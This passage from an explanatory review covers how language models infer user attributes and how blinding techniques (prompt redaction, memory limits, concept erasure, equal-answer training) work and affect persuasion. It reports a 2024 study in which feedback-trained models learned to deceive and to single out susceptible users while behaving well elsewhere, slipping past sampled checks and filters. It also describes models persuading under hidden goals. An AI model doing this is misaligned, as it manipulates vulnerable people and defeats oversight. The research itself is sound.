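# Techniques for blinding language models to user attributes, and their side effects

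## How a language model learns who its user is

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on all the text before it. That text includes what the user has typed and often notes about the user, so the same question can get different answers for different people. User attributes are facts about the person asking, such as age, gender, race, education, income, political views or health, whether the user stated them or the model guessed them. Blinding is any measure that stops a model from having this information or acting on it. A model that adapts to its user can make a reply easier to follow by suiting it to their education, but it can also use their worries to make a sales pitch harder to resist. The four main blinding techniques are removing personal details from the prompt, limiting what the assistant remembers, erasing demographic information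 from the model's internal state, and training the model to answer different people alike.

Suppose a baker types into a chatbot, "I want to borrow $40,000 for a second oven. How should I go about it?" She is 58, left school at 16 and owns a shop in a village. Her message mentions none of this, but these facts can still reach the model in four ways.

### Four routes

The baker may state the facts herself, in this message or three messages later, when she adds that the shop clears $3,000 a month.

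The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, can also supply information about the user. Before her question reaches the model, the operator's software may attach a customer profile from her account or notes that a memory feature saved from earlier chats. She may never see this information. The model receives the profile, notes and question as one run of text, so a line such as "customer, 58, rural postcode" can shape the answer just as if she had typed it.

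A language model can also infer user attributes from spelling, vocabulary, choice of topic or a first name at the end of a message, all of which correlate with who people are. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), a study that inferred sensitive attributes from Reddit comments, concluded that language carries signs of identity that writers may not mean to reveal. When a model adapts its answer to attributes it has guessed this way, this is called implicit personalization. These guesses can be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treats the ability of language models to infer facts about a writer as well established, yet it documents six frontier models misjudging writers' ages with poorly calibrated confidence. Its test used only three texts with ages on record, so it shows that such errors happen but gives little idea of how often.

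Lastly, devices can measure the baker. If she speaks to the assistant, a microphone picks up the pitch and tremor of her voice. A watch or headset can report her heart rate or pupil size.

These routes differ in who can block them. The operator can leave out a profile or a sensor reading, and the baker can leave out her income. Neither can as easily stop the model from inferring attributes, because the request itself contains the cues. For example, the baker has to mention her bakery oven to ask about it.

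### Activations, probes and the dashboard study

A language model converts each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers using information from earlier fragments. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, each fragment has 5,120 activations at each layer. None of them is labelled "gender" or "age", so researchers test whether the activations contain information about such attributes by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and outputs a guess.

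Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes of this kind for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, partly because these attributes influence real decisions such as loan approvals. Each probe computes p = σ(x · θ), where x is the list of 5,120 activations, θ is a list of 5,120 weights learned from examples, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. Each probe separates one category of an attribute from the others, such as "older adult" from the other age groups.

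Training the probes required conversations with users whose attributes were known. No suitable collection existed, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat generate 13,900 conversations by playing users with an assigned attribute. After the last user message, they appended "I think the [attribute] of this user is" and read the activations at the end of the sentence. On held-out conversations, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. Accuracy generally rose with depth in the network, which they took as a sign that the probes were detecting something the model had inferred, not just the raw text.

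Garg (2026) concludes in *How High Is 0.6?* that the published probe accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. Garg trained classifiers on the same conversations as the probes, using only short runs of words and letters. These classifiers reached 92% to 98% accuracy, and each of the four published probe scores fell within the margin of error of the text-only score. The invented users' attributes could therefore be predicted from the wording alone. When Garg trained the text-only classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the dialogue.

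Garg's objection does not apply to the dashboard study's second line of evidence, in which Chen and colleagues changed the model's activations and observed its answers. They trained another set of probes at the end of the user's last message, then added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in layers 20 to 29 while the model wrote its reply. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions twice, steering it towards opposite groups, and had GPT-4 identify which answer belonged to which group. GPT-4 was right in 93% to 100% of cases. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unaltered model suggested direct and connecting flights, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status it claimed that there were no direct flights. The answers therefore depend on these directions in the activations when researchers make large changes along them, but these results don't establish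 whether an ordinary conversation changes the activations that much.

Nineteen people then used a chatbot with a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings as they typed. After six turns, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time. But all nineteen held degrees, at least seventeen were between 18 and 34, and eleven were women, so a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored 82% or better. The display's errors were more informative than its accuracy. When the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, the dashboard showed him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases, in which a reading was wrong about the person but still matched the model's behaviour.

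Later work with human participants' conversations suggests a weaker signal than the 2024 accuracies implied. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), linear probes on Gemma and Llama models beat both random guessing and always naming the most common group, but only in some of the later layers. When prompted directly to assign age groups, the frontier model Kimi K2.6 scored 50.5 on a 100-point scale of classification quality, compared with 33.3 for random guessing and 52.8 for always naming the most common group.

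### Guesses from bare questions

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would infer a user's attributes from questions that held no evidence of them. The 212 questions, such as "How do I apply for a business loan?", contained no names, gendered pronouns or culturally specific references. The prompt told each model to reason about the user's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education, with two options for each. The right response was to decline, and a model's score was the share of questions on which it named a value anyway.

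GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed user attributes almost every time, and GPT-5 almost never did. Size did not explain the difference, as several mid-sized models guessed more than larger ones. Some models avoided guessing only the attributes that bias audits usually check. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rarely guessed race or gender but guessed the user's education level for more than 95% of the questions. Most models' guesses leaned towards a user who is male, white, well-off, urban and highly educated, which would disadvantage users who don't fit that profile.

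A model's ability to guess a user's gender when asked doesn't show that it does so unprompted. Panda and colleagues tested for unprompted guessing in three of the 18 models, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, by comparing each model's plain answer with one written for a man and one written for a woman. The plain answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. On questions where GPT-4.1 mini had guessed "male", the average distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the distances were 0.89 and 0.90, a negligible effect. They interpret the difference as silent personalization, but it could also arise without any hidden guess. If a topic is associated with men in the training data, telling the model that the user is a man adds little information, so it would change the answer less than telling it that the user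 is a woman.

An instruction to abstain removed nearly all guesses about gender and race, though some about education remained. Both this instruction and GPT-5's tendency to decline control what the model writes, but they don't determine what it computes while producing an ordinary answer.

Neuron-level tracing examines that computation directly. It works backwards from one output word and gives each neuron, a single number inside a layer, a share of the credit for that word. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia information box about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, up to the gender field, and the model filled in "Male". They traced the word in that field across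 many such prompts and found neurons whose credit tracked the inferred gender, including one in layer 24 that separated the "male" cases from the others without error.

Arora and colleagues call their dataset "relatively contrived", and it is, since the format forces the model to commit to a gender. Their more useful observation for blinding is that the model's inferences about the user appear at no fixed position in the text. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem for their reading probes by appending a sentence that asked for the attribute. This gave the estimate a known position but may also have prompted the model to form it. Normal use includes no such sentence to show where the estimate should be erased.

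### Three things blinding can mean

The baker's gender could be hidden from the model in three senses.

A user attribute could be absent from the input, meaning that nothing in the input gives evidence of it. This is a strict condition, because an input that never states the user's gender may still contain a first name or phrasing that suggests it. Checking the condition requires examining the input.

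A cue to a user attribute could remain in the text even though a classifier can no longer recover the attribute from the model's activations. Changing the activations to achieve this is called concept erasure. Whether an attribute is recoverable depends on the class of classifier, since one that a linear probe can't recover may still be recoverable with a more complex probe. Checking whether erasure worked means training new probes on the altered activations.

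A model may also encode a user attribute without using it, so that a probe can recover the attribute but the model's answer does not depend on it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) provides a clear case, although with simulated survey respondents rather than chat users. The study had Mistral-7B represent 169 demographic groups and compared how far apart the groups were inside the model with how far apart their real answers were in Pew surveys. At some points in the network the two matched fairly well, with correlations up to 0.63. A probe on one small component came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. This shows that a successful probe is poor evidence of unequal treatment. However, one 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of task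 cannot show that such attributes usually go unused, and an attribute that has little effect on a survey answer may still affect advice about a loan.

The four techniques act at different points between the baker's keyboard and the reply, and they aim at different senses of the word.

| Technique | Where it acts | Sense of blinding | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal details from the prompt | The text, before the model reads it | Absent | Cues in wording and topic |
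| Limiting memory | The profile and notes that the operator attaches | Absent | Everything in the current conversation |
| Erasing demographic information | The activations, while the model processes the text | Unreadable | Traces that other classifiers can read |
| Training for equal answers | The model's weights, before release | Unused | Dependence on cues that the training did not vary |

### Which attributes ought to matter

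Researchers test whether a model uses an attribute by comparing its answers to a counterfactual pair, two prompts that differ only in the user attribute they express. For the baker, the prompts in one pair might begin "I'm a woman who runs a bakery" and "I'm a man who runs a bakery", followed by the same question about the $40,000. Another pair might keep the gender fixed and change the shop's monthly profit from $1,500 to $8,000. A model shows counterfactual invariance when its answers to both prompts in a pair have the same substance and tone.

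Invariance is the right result for the first pair. The application steps, required documents and fee warnings do not depend on whether the borrower is a man or a woman, and the explanation should be equally patient for both. Invariance would be a failure for the second pair. At 10% interest over five years, the loan costs about $850 a month, which is more than half of the smaller shop's monthly profit and about a tenth of the larger one's. Good advice to the smaller shop's owner may be to lease the oven or buy a used one. Income, unlike gender, is therefore a relevant attribute for this request, meaning that it changes what a correct or safe answer would be.

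The classification holds only for this request. If the baker next asks which grants she could apply for, her gender matters if some of them are open only to businesses owned by women. Hiding her gender from the model in every conversation would protect her in the first exchange but cost her money when she asks about grants.

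## How much persuasion depends on knowing the person

Suppose the baker's chatbot belongs to a lender that has told it to talk her into the $40,000 loan. It could warn her that the interest rate goes up on Friday, which would put pressure on almost anyone. It could also tell her that, at 58, she has one last chance to build a shop worth selling when she retires. The appeal to her age is targeted persuasion, meaning persuasion whose content or style fits the person's attributes. Blinding could prevent that appeal, but not the warning about Friday. How well blinding protects against manipulation therefore depends on how much of a model's influence comes from knowing the person.

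Researchers measure this by having a model try to persuade two groups of people, giving it personal information about the people in only one group. The difference in opinion change between the groups is the effect of that information.

### The largest experiment

The largest test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, and several universities. It had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 42,357 adults in the UK. The usual participant count of 76,977 is the total across three studies and includes some people more than once.

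Participants first rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged between two and ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them of an assigned position without revealing that goal. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards participants rated the statements again, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. They report the difference in percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the scale.

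They supplied personal information in three ways:

- **In the prompt.** They added the participant's starting score and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- **Through fine-tuning**, the further training of an existing model. They trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, roughly half of which came with personal details. These included age, gender, education, ideology, party and trust in AI.
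- **Through a reward model**, a separate model that scores possible replies. At each turn it picked the most persuasive of 12 or 20 candidates, and half the time it could see the personal details while choosing.

Averaged over all methods and studies, personal information added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect that was 8.5 points without it. It therefore accounted for about 4.8% of the total effect of a personalized conversation (2.5% to 7% across the interval). Withholding the information from these models would have left about 95% of their persuasive effect.

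The wording of the instructions mattered more. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 pp, while models told to lead with facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 pp, a difference about five times the 0.43 pp gain from personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues had published the same gain and interval in a July 2025 preprint, and the later manuscript adds the 8.5 pp baseline needed for the ratio.

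The pooled figure combines eleven separate estimates:

| Study | Who tuned the model for chat | Added persuasion training | Gain from personal information (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Researchers | None | +0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| 1, first conversation | Developer | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second conversation | Developer | None | +0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
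| 2 | Researchers | None | +0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Researchers | Fine-tuning | +0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Researchers | Reward model | +0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Researchers | Both | +0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Developer | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2 | Developer | Reward model | +0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developer | None | +0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developer | Reward model | +0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

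Every estimate is below 1 percentage point, but seven of the eleven intervals extend past it, so the gain could be somewhat larger in a particular setting. In Study 2, personal information seemed to help most when a reward model chose the replies. The pattern reversed in Study 3, which suggests it was chance.

The 5% figure also comes from a particular setting, in which paid volunteers from an online panel discussed public policy with models from spring 2025 or earlier. A lender's chatbot with access to a customer's debts has information more useful than party affiliation, and it could influence a decision with more money at stake.

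### What the unpersonalized models could still read

The models that received no personal information were not blind, because they read everything the participant typed, and most of their prompts told them to respond to the user's specific statements. If the baker had taken part and written "the bank turned me down last year, probably because of my age", her message would have revealed her worry and her rough age to a model without her profile. The model could also have guessed at attributes from her wording, as the models in the previous section's studies did. The 0.43 pp therefore measures what supplied information adds to a model that already reads its user's messages. Measuring the full effect of blinding would require a model that could use neither source.

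The same experiments give a rough idea of how large that full effect could be, because some participants read a single 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and its conversations moved it by 2.94 pp more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 pp and 3.60 pp more. The messages, which couldn't respond to the reader, were thus about two thirds as persuasive as the conversations. The remaining third includes any tailoring to the person, along with everything else that conversation adds, such as more facts, longer attention and answers to objections. Blinding a model to user attributes would remove only the tailoring, so it would probably have reduced the effect of these conversations by well under 3 pp.

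Two of the prompting strategies relied on learning about the participant during the conversation, and both persuaded people less than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which the model draws out a person's views and shows that it has listened before making its case, did 1.53 pp worse. Moral reframing, in which the model finds out what a person values and argues in those terms, did 0.78 pp worse. This is probably because the model used turns to ask questions when it could have been giving facts. In one set of conversations, deep canvassing produced fewer than one checkable claim on average, compared with eight under the instruction to give information. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better for human canvassers than for current models.

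### What training for persuasion adds

Training a model to persuade also did more than telling it about the listener. The reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, added 2.32 pp to the 7.3 pp baseline of two open Llama models from Meta. It raised the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.93 to 8.97 pp, slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, though the reward model was itself a modified GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations alone added a negligible 0.26 pp. Commercial models started from a higher baseline of 9.8 pp and gained only 0.63 pp from the reward model.

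Ordinary commercial training can have a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's further training because they estimate that the two versions are equal in scale.

To measure the combined effect of these factors, they used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given their combination of model, prompt, training and personal information. These moved opinion by 15.9 pp on average, compared with 9.4 pp for all conversations, but the share of inaccurate claims was also higher, at 30% compared with 16%. Most of the extra influence came from factors that blinding does not affect. An operator that lost its customer profiles could more than compensate by telling its model to cite more facts, if it was not already doing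 so.

### The GPT-4 debates

Researchers often cite an earlier experiment as evidence that personal information makes a model far more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) recruited 820 people in the United States for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

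Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a person (confidence interval 26.3% to 161.4%).

The 81.7% compares GPT-4 with the information to human debaters without it, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human. GPT-4 without the information also did better than the human debaters, by 21.3%, although that difference could easily be chance. Dividing the two odds ratios, 1.817 by 1.213, gives an indirect estimate that the information raised the odds by about 50%. If 30 people in 100 would otherwise have ended above a given point on the scale, 50% higher odds would raise that to 39. This effect is hard to convert into percentage points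 of average opinion, but it looks much larger than the UK result.

The debate format may explain part of the difference. Participants argued for randomly assigned sides, so their messages revealed little about their beliefs. GPT-4 without the personal information was therefore closer to blind than the unpersonalized models in the UK study, which discussed people's own opinions with them. Sample size may explain more of it. With 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance, and small studies that find one tend to overestimate it. Human debaters who received the same information gained no measurable advantage from it.

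### Donation appeals and wrong guesses

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured persuasion by how much money people gave away, rather than by changes in their opinions. In two studies, Americans saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, and some addressed the reader's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Others addressed the wrong kind of reader, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

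In the first study, with 658 participants, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalized posts drew 13.7% of the bonus each, against 11.1% for generic posts. That is about a quarter more, but the difference is only a quarter of a cent per post. These figures also combine posts written by people with posts written by GPT-4.5. Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the second used new human writers, who wrote for readers like themselves. Participants in the second study rated GPT-4.5's generic and personalized posts as equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7. The evidence that personalization made GPT-4.5's posts more persuasive is therefore weak.

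These studies come closer to testing a blind writer than the conversational studies do, because a generic post contains nothing about its reader and cannot adapt to a reply. Even compared with generic posts, correctly personalized posts were either no more persuasive or slightly more persuasive.

Personalizing to the wrong traits could make an appeal less persuasive. In the first study, donations were lower for mismatched posts than for generic ones, but in the second they were level at 11.0%. In both studies, participants rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones. These mismatches reversed most of a reader's traits at once, so a model that gets one trait wrong would probably lose less persuasiveness. Panda and colleagues found that most models assume a male, white, well-off user. For people who don't fit that profile, blinding could make a model's appeals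 slightly more persuasive by removing its mistakes.

### Reading the body

A watch or headset gives a model information that its user never chose to reveal. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information helps a model persuade. Each of their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded heart rate and pupil size, and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received the readings for each turn. Participants learned this only halfway through the session.

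Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot with the readings 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the chatbot without them 2.33. Across all the conversations, the readings were associated with an extra shift in opinion of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side on a 7-point scale, or about 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and 12 of 46 without them.

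That would be about 20 times the gain in the UK study, but the readings may not have caused it. Wei and colleagues gave the chatbot the readings along with an instruction to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it, and they removed both from the other conversations. The instruction mattered in a test before the main study. Judges saw emotion-based adaptation in 251 of 252 cases when the model had the readings and the instruction, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the readings. The study had no condition in which the chatbot received the instruction and made-up readings, which would have separated their effects.

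The chatbot also used question marks in fewer of its replies, 68% with the readings and the instruction compared with 92% otherwise. If its more assertive style persuaded people, a model without access to a sensor could do the same. The confidence interval for the opinion shift runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points, so the effect could be close to zero.

Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after they learned about the sensing, and the advantage of the readings shrank from 1.42 points to a statistically insignificant 0.33. Their opinions still moved about as much as before. The drop in ratings could have come from the disclosure or from the order of the conversations, since the disclosure always came at the midpoint.

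### When knowing the person can help at all

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalization can work only if different people respond best to different messages. Let τ(m, x) be the change in opinion that message m produces in a person with attributes x. The most that a persuader can gain by knowing x is

G = E[maxₘ τ(m, x)] − maxₘ E[τ(m, x)]

where E is the average over everyone addressed. The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the effect of the best single message for everyone.

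Suppose half the audience is young and half is old. Message A moves young people by 10 pp and old people by 8 pp, while message B moves young people by 8 pp and old people by 10 pp. Sending either message to everyone achieves 9 pp on average, and sending each group its better message achieves 10 pp, so G is 1 pp. Now suppose message A moves young people by 14 pp and old people by 4 pp, while message B moves them by 12 pp and 2 pp. Young people are far easier to persuade, but message A is better for both groups, so G is zero.

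The measured gain could be small because G is small, with most people responding to the same arguments, or because G is large but the models were bad at finding the right message for each person. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the first explanation, which fits their finding that facts persuade best. If they are right, more capable models will gain little from personal information. If the limit is the models' skill at tailoring, the gain could grow and make the 5% figure out of date.

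*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill more directly. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of their beliefs and desires, and "planning" means using that understanding to decide what to say. The persuader had to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The listener lacked four of the nine facts. Learning two particular ones would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose another. The persuader therefore had to know what the listener valued and what it already knew. In one condition the persuader was shown this information, and in the other it had to ask.

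In the first experiment, the listener was a program that answered questions truthfully and responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see the program's values and knowledge, but no better than chance when it had to ask for them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. The drop in o3's performance is encouraging for blinding, but o3 is a 2025 model, and later ones may be better at asking.

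The advantage of hiding the information mostly disappeared with human listeners. In two further experiments, people acted out assigned values in the first and followed their own in the second. o3 persuaded them more successfully than human persuaders did, although its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the listener's details. Moore and colleagues conclude that people, unlike the program, respond to rhetoric that doesn't depend on what they know or want. Blinding can stop a model from choosing arguments to fit a listener, but the model can still use this kind of rhetoric.

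### Averages and susceptible people

An average gain of 0.43 pp could mean that every participant moved an extra 0.43 pp, or that 2% of them moved an extra 21.5 pp and nobody else was affected. The second case would be much more worrying, but Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates describe groups of people, so they can't distinguish between the two. The most vulnerable people are also unlikely to appear in the data, because anyone who failed a short writing test could not take part. And each conversation lasted minutes, so the results don't show what a model could do with someone who confides in it every day.

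G leaves out what a persuader can gain by choosing whom to approach. In the example where message A was best for everyone, a persuader gained nothing by tailoring its words to the person, but it could still gain by approaching the young, who were much easier to persuade. In the UK study, participants who initially disagreed with the model's position shifted by 15.2 pp on average, compared with 9.4 pp for all participants, partly because they had more room to shift. An operator could use personal information to find people who are lonely, in debt or quick to trust, and then use the same sales pitch on each of them. None of these experiments allowed a model to do that.

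Models can also learn to pick out susceptible people without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A check on a sample of ordinary conversations would rarely catch this. Adding safety training, or a second model to filter out harmful replies, helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation.

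Blinding might matter more for manipulation than it does in the average results. Suppose a model gains g in approval when it manipulates a susceptible user and loses l when it tries this on anyone else. If the model can tell users apart, it can manipulate only the susceptible 2% and gain approval whenever g is above zero. A blinded model has to treat everyone the same, so manipulation raises its approval only if 0.02 × g is greater than 0.98 × l, which means g must be more than 49 times l. Blinding would therefore remove most of the incentive to manipulate, even though it would barely change the average persuasive effect.

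This holds only if blinding hides whatever marks a user as susceptible. People reveal loneliness or desperation in what they type, so a developer would have to train the model to ignore those cues as well as delete the user's profile. But a model that ignored signs of desperation would miss some of the users who most need careful answers. The 2024 experiments also used simulated users, so they show what this kind of training can teach a model, not how often deployed chatbots single out real people.

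## Removing personal details from the prompt

The most direct way to blind a chatbot is to change the text it receives. The operator can add an instruction to ignore who the user is, delete the words that identify the user, or have a model rewrite the request so that only relevant attributes remain. These methods don't require access to the model's activations, so a lender that rents its chatbot from a technology company could use any of them.

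### Telling the model to ignore identity

A one-sentence instruction to treat users alike can make a model's answers more consistent across users. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) told Llama-3.1 8B who the user was, then measured how much its exam accuracy and its refusals of unsafe requests varied across identities. Four such instructions cut this variation by 41% to 48%, but they often lowered the model's overall performance.

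A model's answers can become more even across groups without matching what it would say if it did not know the person's identity. Christian and Mazor (2026) measured this difference in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's gender and race to make 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each decision that left out both attributes and used "they". The people described were applicants, not chatbot users, but the study also tested whether a model can disregard what it has read.

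For each prompt, Christian and Mazor recorded the log-odds of "yes" over "no", a scale on which each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance between a model's log-odds on a prompt and its log-odds on the version of that prompt without race or gender.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
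| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Answer as if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The original, then a redacted copy to answer instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions narrowed most of the average gaps between groups, although both models still favoured Black applicants under the first three. They also shifted individual decisions. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default but disfavoured them when told to answer as if it didn't know their gender. The distances from the blind answers may overstate the practical harm, since an answer that is already almost certainly "yes" can move several points without becoming a "no".

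The last row shows that adding a redacted prompt doesn't help much while the original is still in the conversation. Giving the redacted prompt to a fresh instance of the model and reporting that instance's answer back did work. Both models mostly adopted the reported answer, and their answers came closer to the blind ones than with any instruction.

Anti-bias instructions that work in a simple test can also fail in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen job candidates under four different anti-bias instructions. The models showed little bias in simple scenarios. When the scenarios included a company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Implicit Grading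 Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in grading. Two models penalized informal or non-standard English even though the prompt told them not to, and the effects ranged from medium to very large.

Some of an instruction's apparent effect may come from adding any text at all. To check for this, *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) compared an anti-stereotype instruction with a placebo instruction of similar length in two models that read images as well as text. The anti-stereotype instruction did worse than the placebo, and it widened the gaps between socioeconomic settings in one model's salary figures. These results are preliminary, but few tests of instructions include such a control.

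### Deleting identifying terms

Microsoft's Presidio tool scans text for categories such as names and dates and replaces each match with a placeholder. Because it matches by category alone, it replaces these details whether or not the answer depends on them. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a peanut allergy, which matters to someone asking for hiking snacks but not to someone asking for a Python script.

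Huang and colleagues labelled the sensitive details in a set of requests as needed or not needed for the task, then tested Presidio on those requests. Presidio left at least one unneeded detail in 90% of everyday requests. On medical exam questions it removed only about 5% of the needed details, yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 64.2%.

Pronouns are easy to miss too. Christian and Mazor let their models write the redacted prompts themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either in its redacted prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of them, and Qwen2.5-7B left them in 78% of its own.

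Well-chosen deletions do much less damage. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least revealing version of each prompt that still worked. Each detail could be deleted, made vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York") or kept. They started from the most heavily censored version and restored details step by step until the answer passed a check. With GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details in everyday prompts and had to keep only 5.7% intact. On medical and legal multiple-choice questions they could delete 97.1%, but they had selected questions that all nine models in the study answered correctly five times in a row, so harder questions may need more detail.

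This search needs many trial answers for every prompt. Asking a model to predict which details matter is quicker, but Zhou and colleagues found that models do this badly. The models mostly kept more than the search did, often making a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

### Rewriting the request

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, build a pipeline around such a prediction. It has five steps:

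1. A small model that labels words by category finds terms for attributes such as age, race, religion, education, employment and gender.
2. A language model decides whether removing each term would change the facts, rules or constraints needed for a correct answer. If it is uncertain, its instructions tell it to keep the term.
3. It masks the irrelevant terms, by cutting the shortest clause that contains each one or substituting a neutral word such as "individual".
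4. It writes out the remaining request without paraphrasing anything the task needs.
5. The chatbot answers the rewritten request.

Suppose the baker writes, "I'm 58 and Muslim, and I work full time. My back hurts from lifting flour sacks. How should I space out ibuprofen over the day?" The first step marks her age, religion and employment. Working full time doesn't affect how she should take the drug, so the pipeline drops that detail. Her age probably stays, because side effects such as stomach bleeding become more likely with age.

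The relevance test could easily misclassify the religion term. Religion doesn't affect how ibuprofen works, so a model might well mark it as irrelevant and pass on "I'm 58. My back hurts from lifting flour sacks. How should I space out ibuprofen over the day?" A standard answer would suggest taking it with meals. But if the baker is fasting for Ramadan, she eats nothing between dawn and sunset and can't follow that advice. If the model keeps the term, the chatbot might assume that she fasts when she doesn't. The chatbot could avoid both errors by asking whether there are hours when she can't eat, without knowing her religion.

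Zhang and colleagues tested the pipeline with 18 identities and three open models: Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. They put a sentence such as "I am a senior citizen" before questions from four benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MMLU-Pro has hard exam questions, AmbigQA has questions with several valid readings, and StrongReject has harmful requests that a model should refuse. Their measure of identity-dependent bias is

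PB = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − s̄|

where n is the number of identities, sᵢ is the model's score for identity i and s̄ is its average score over all identities. A PB of 1 means that the typical identity's score lies 1 percentage point from the average. (The 2024 study of instructions squared the deviations, so its figures aren't comparable.) The table averages the results over the three models.

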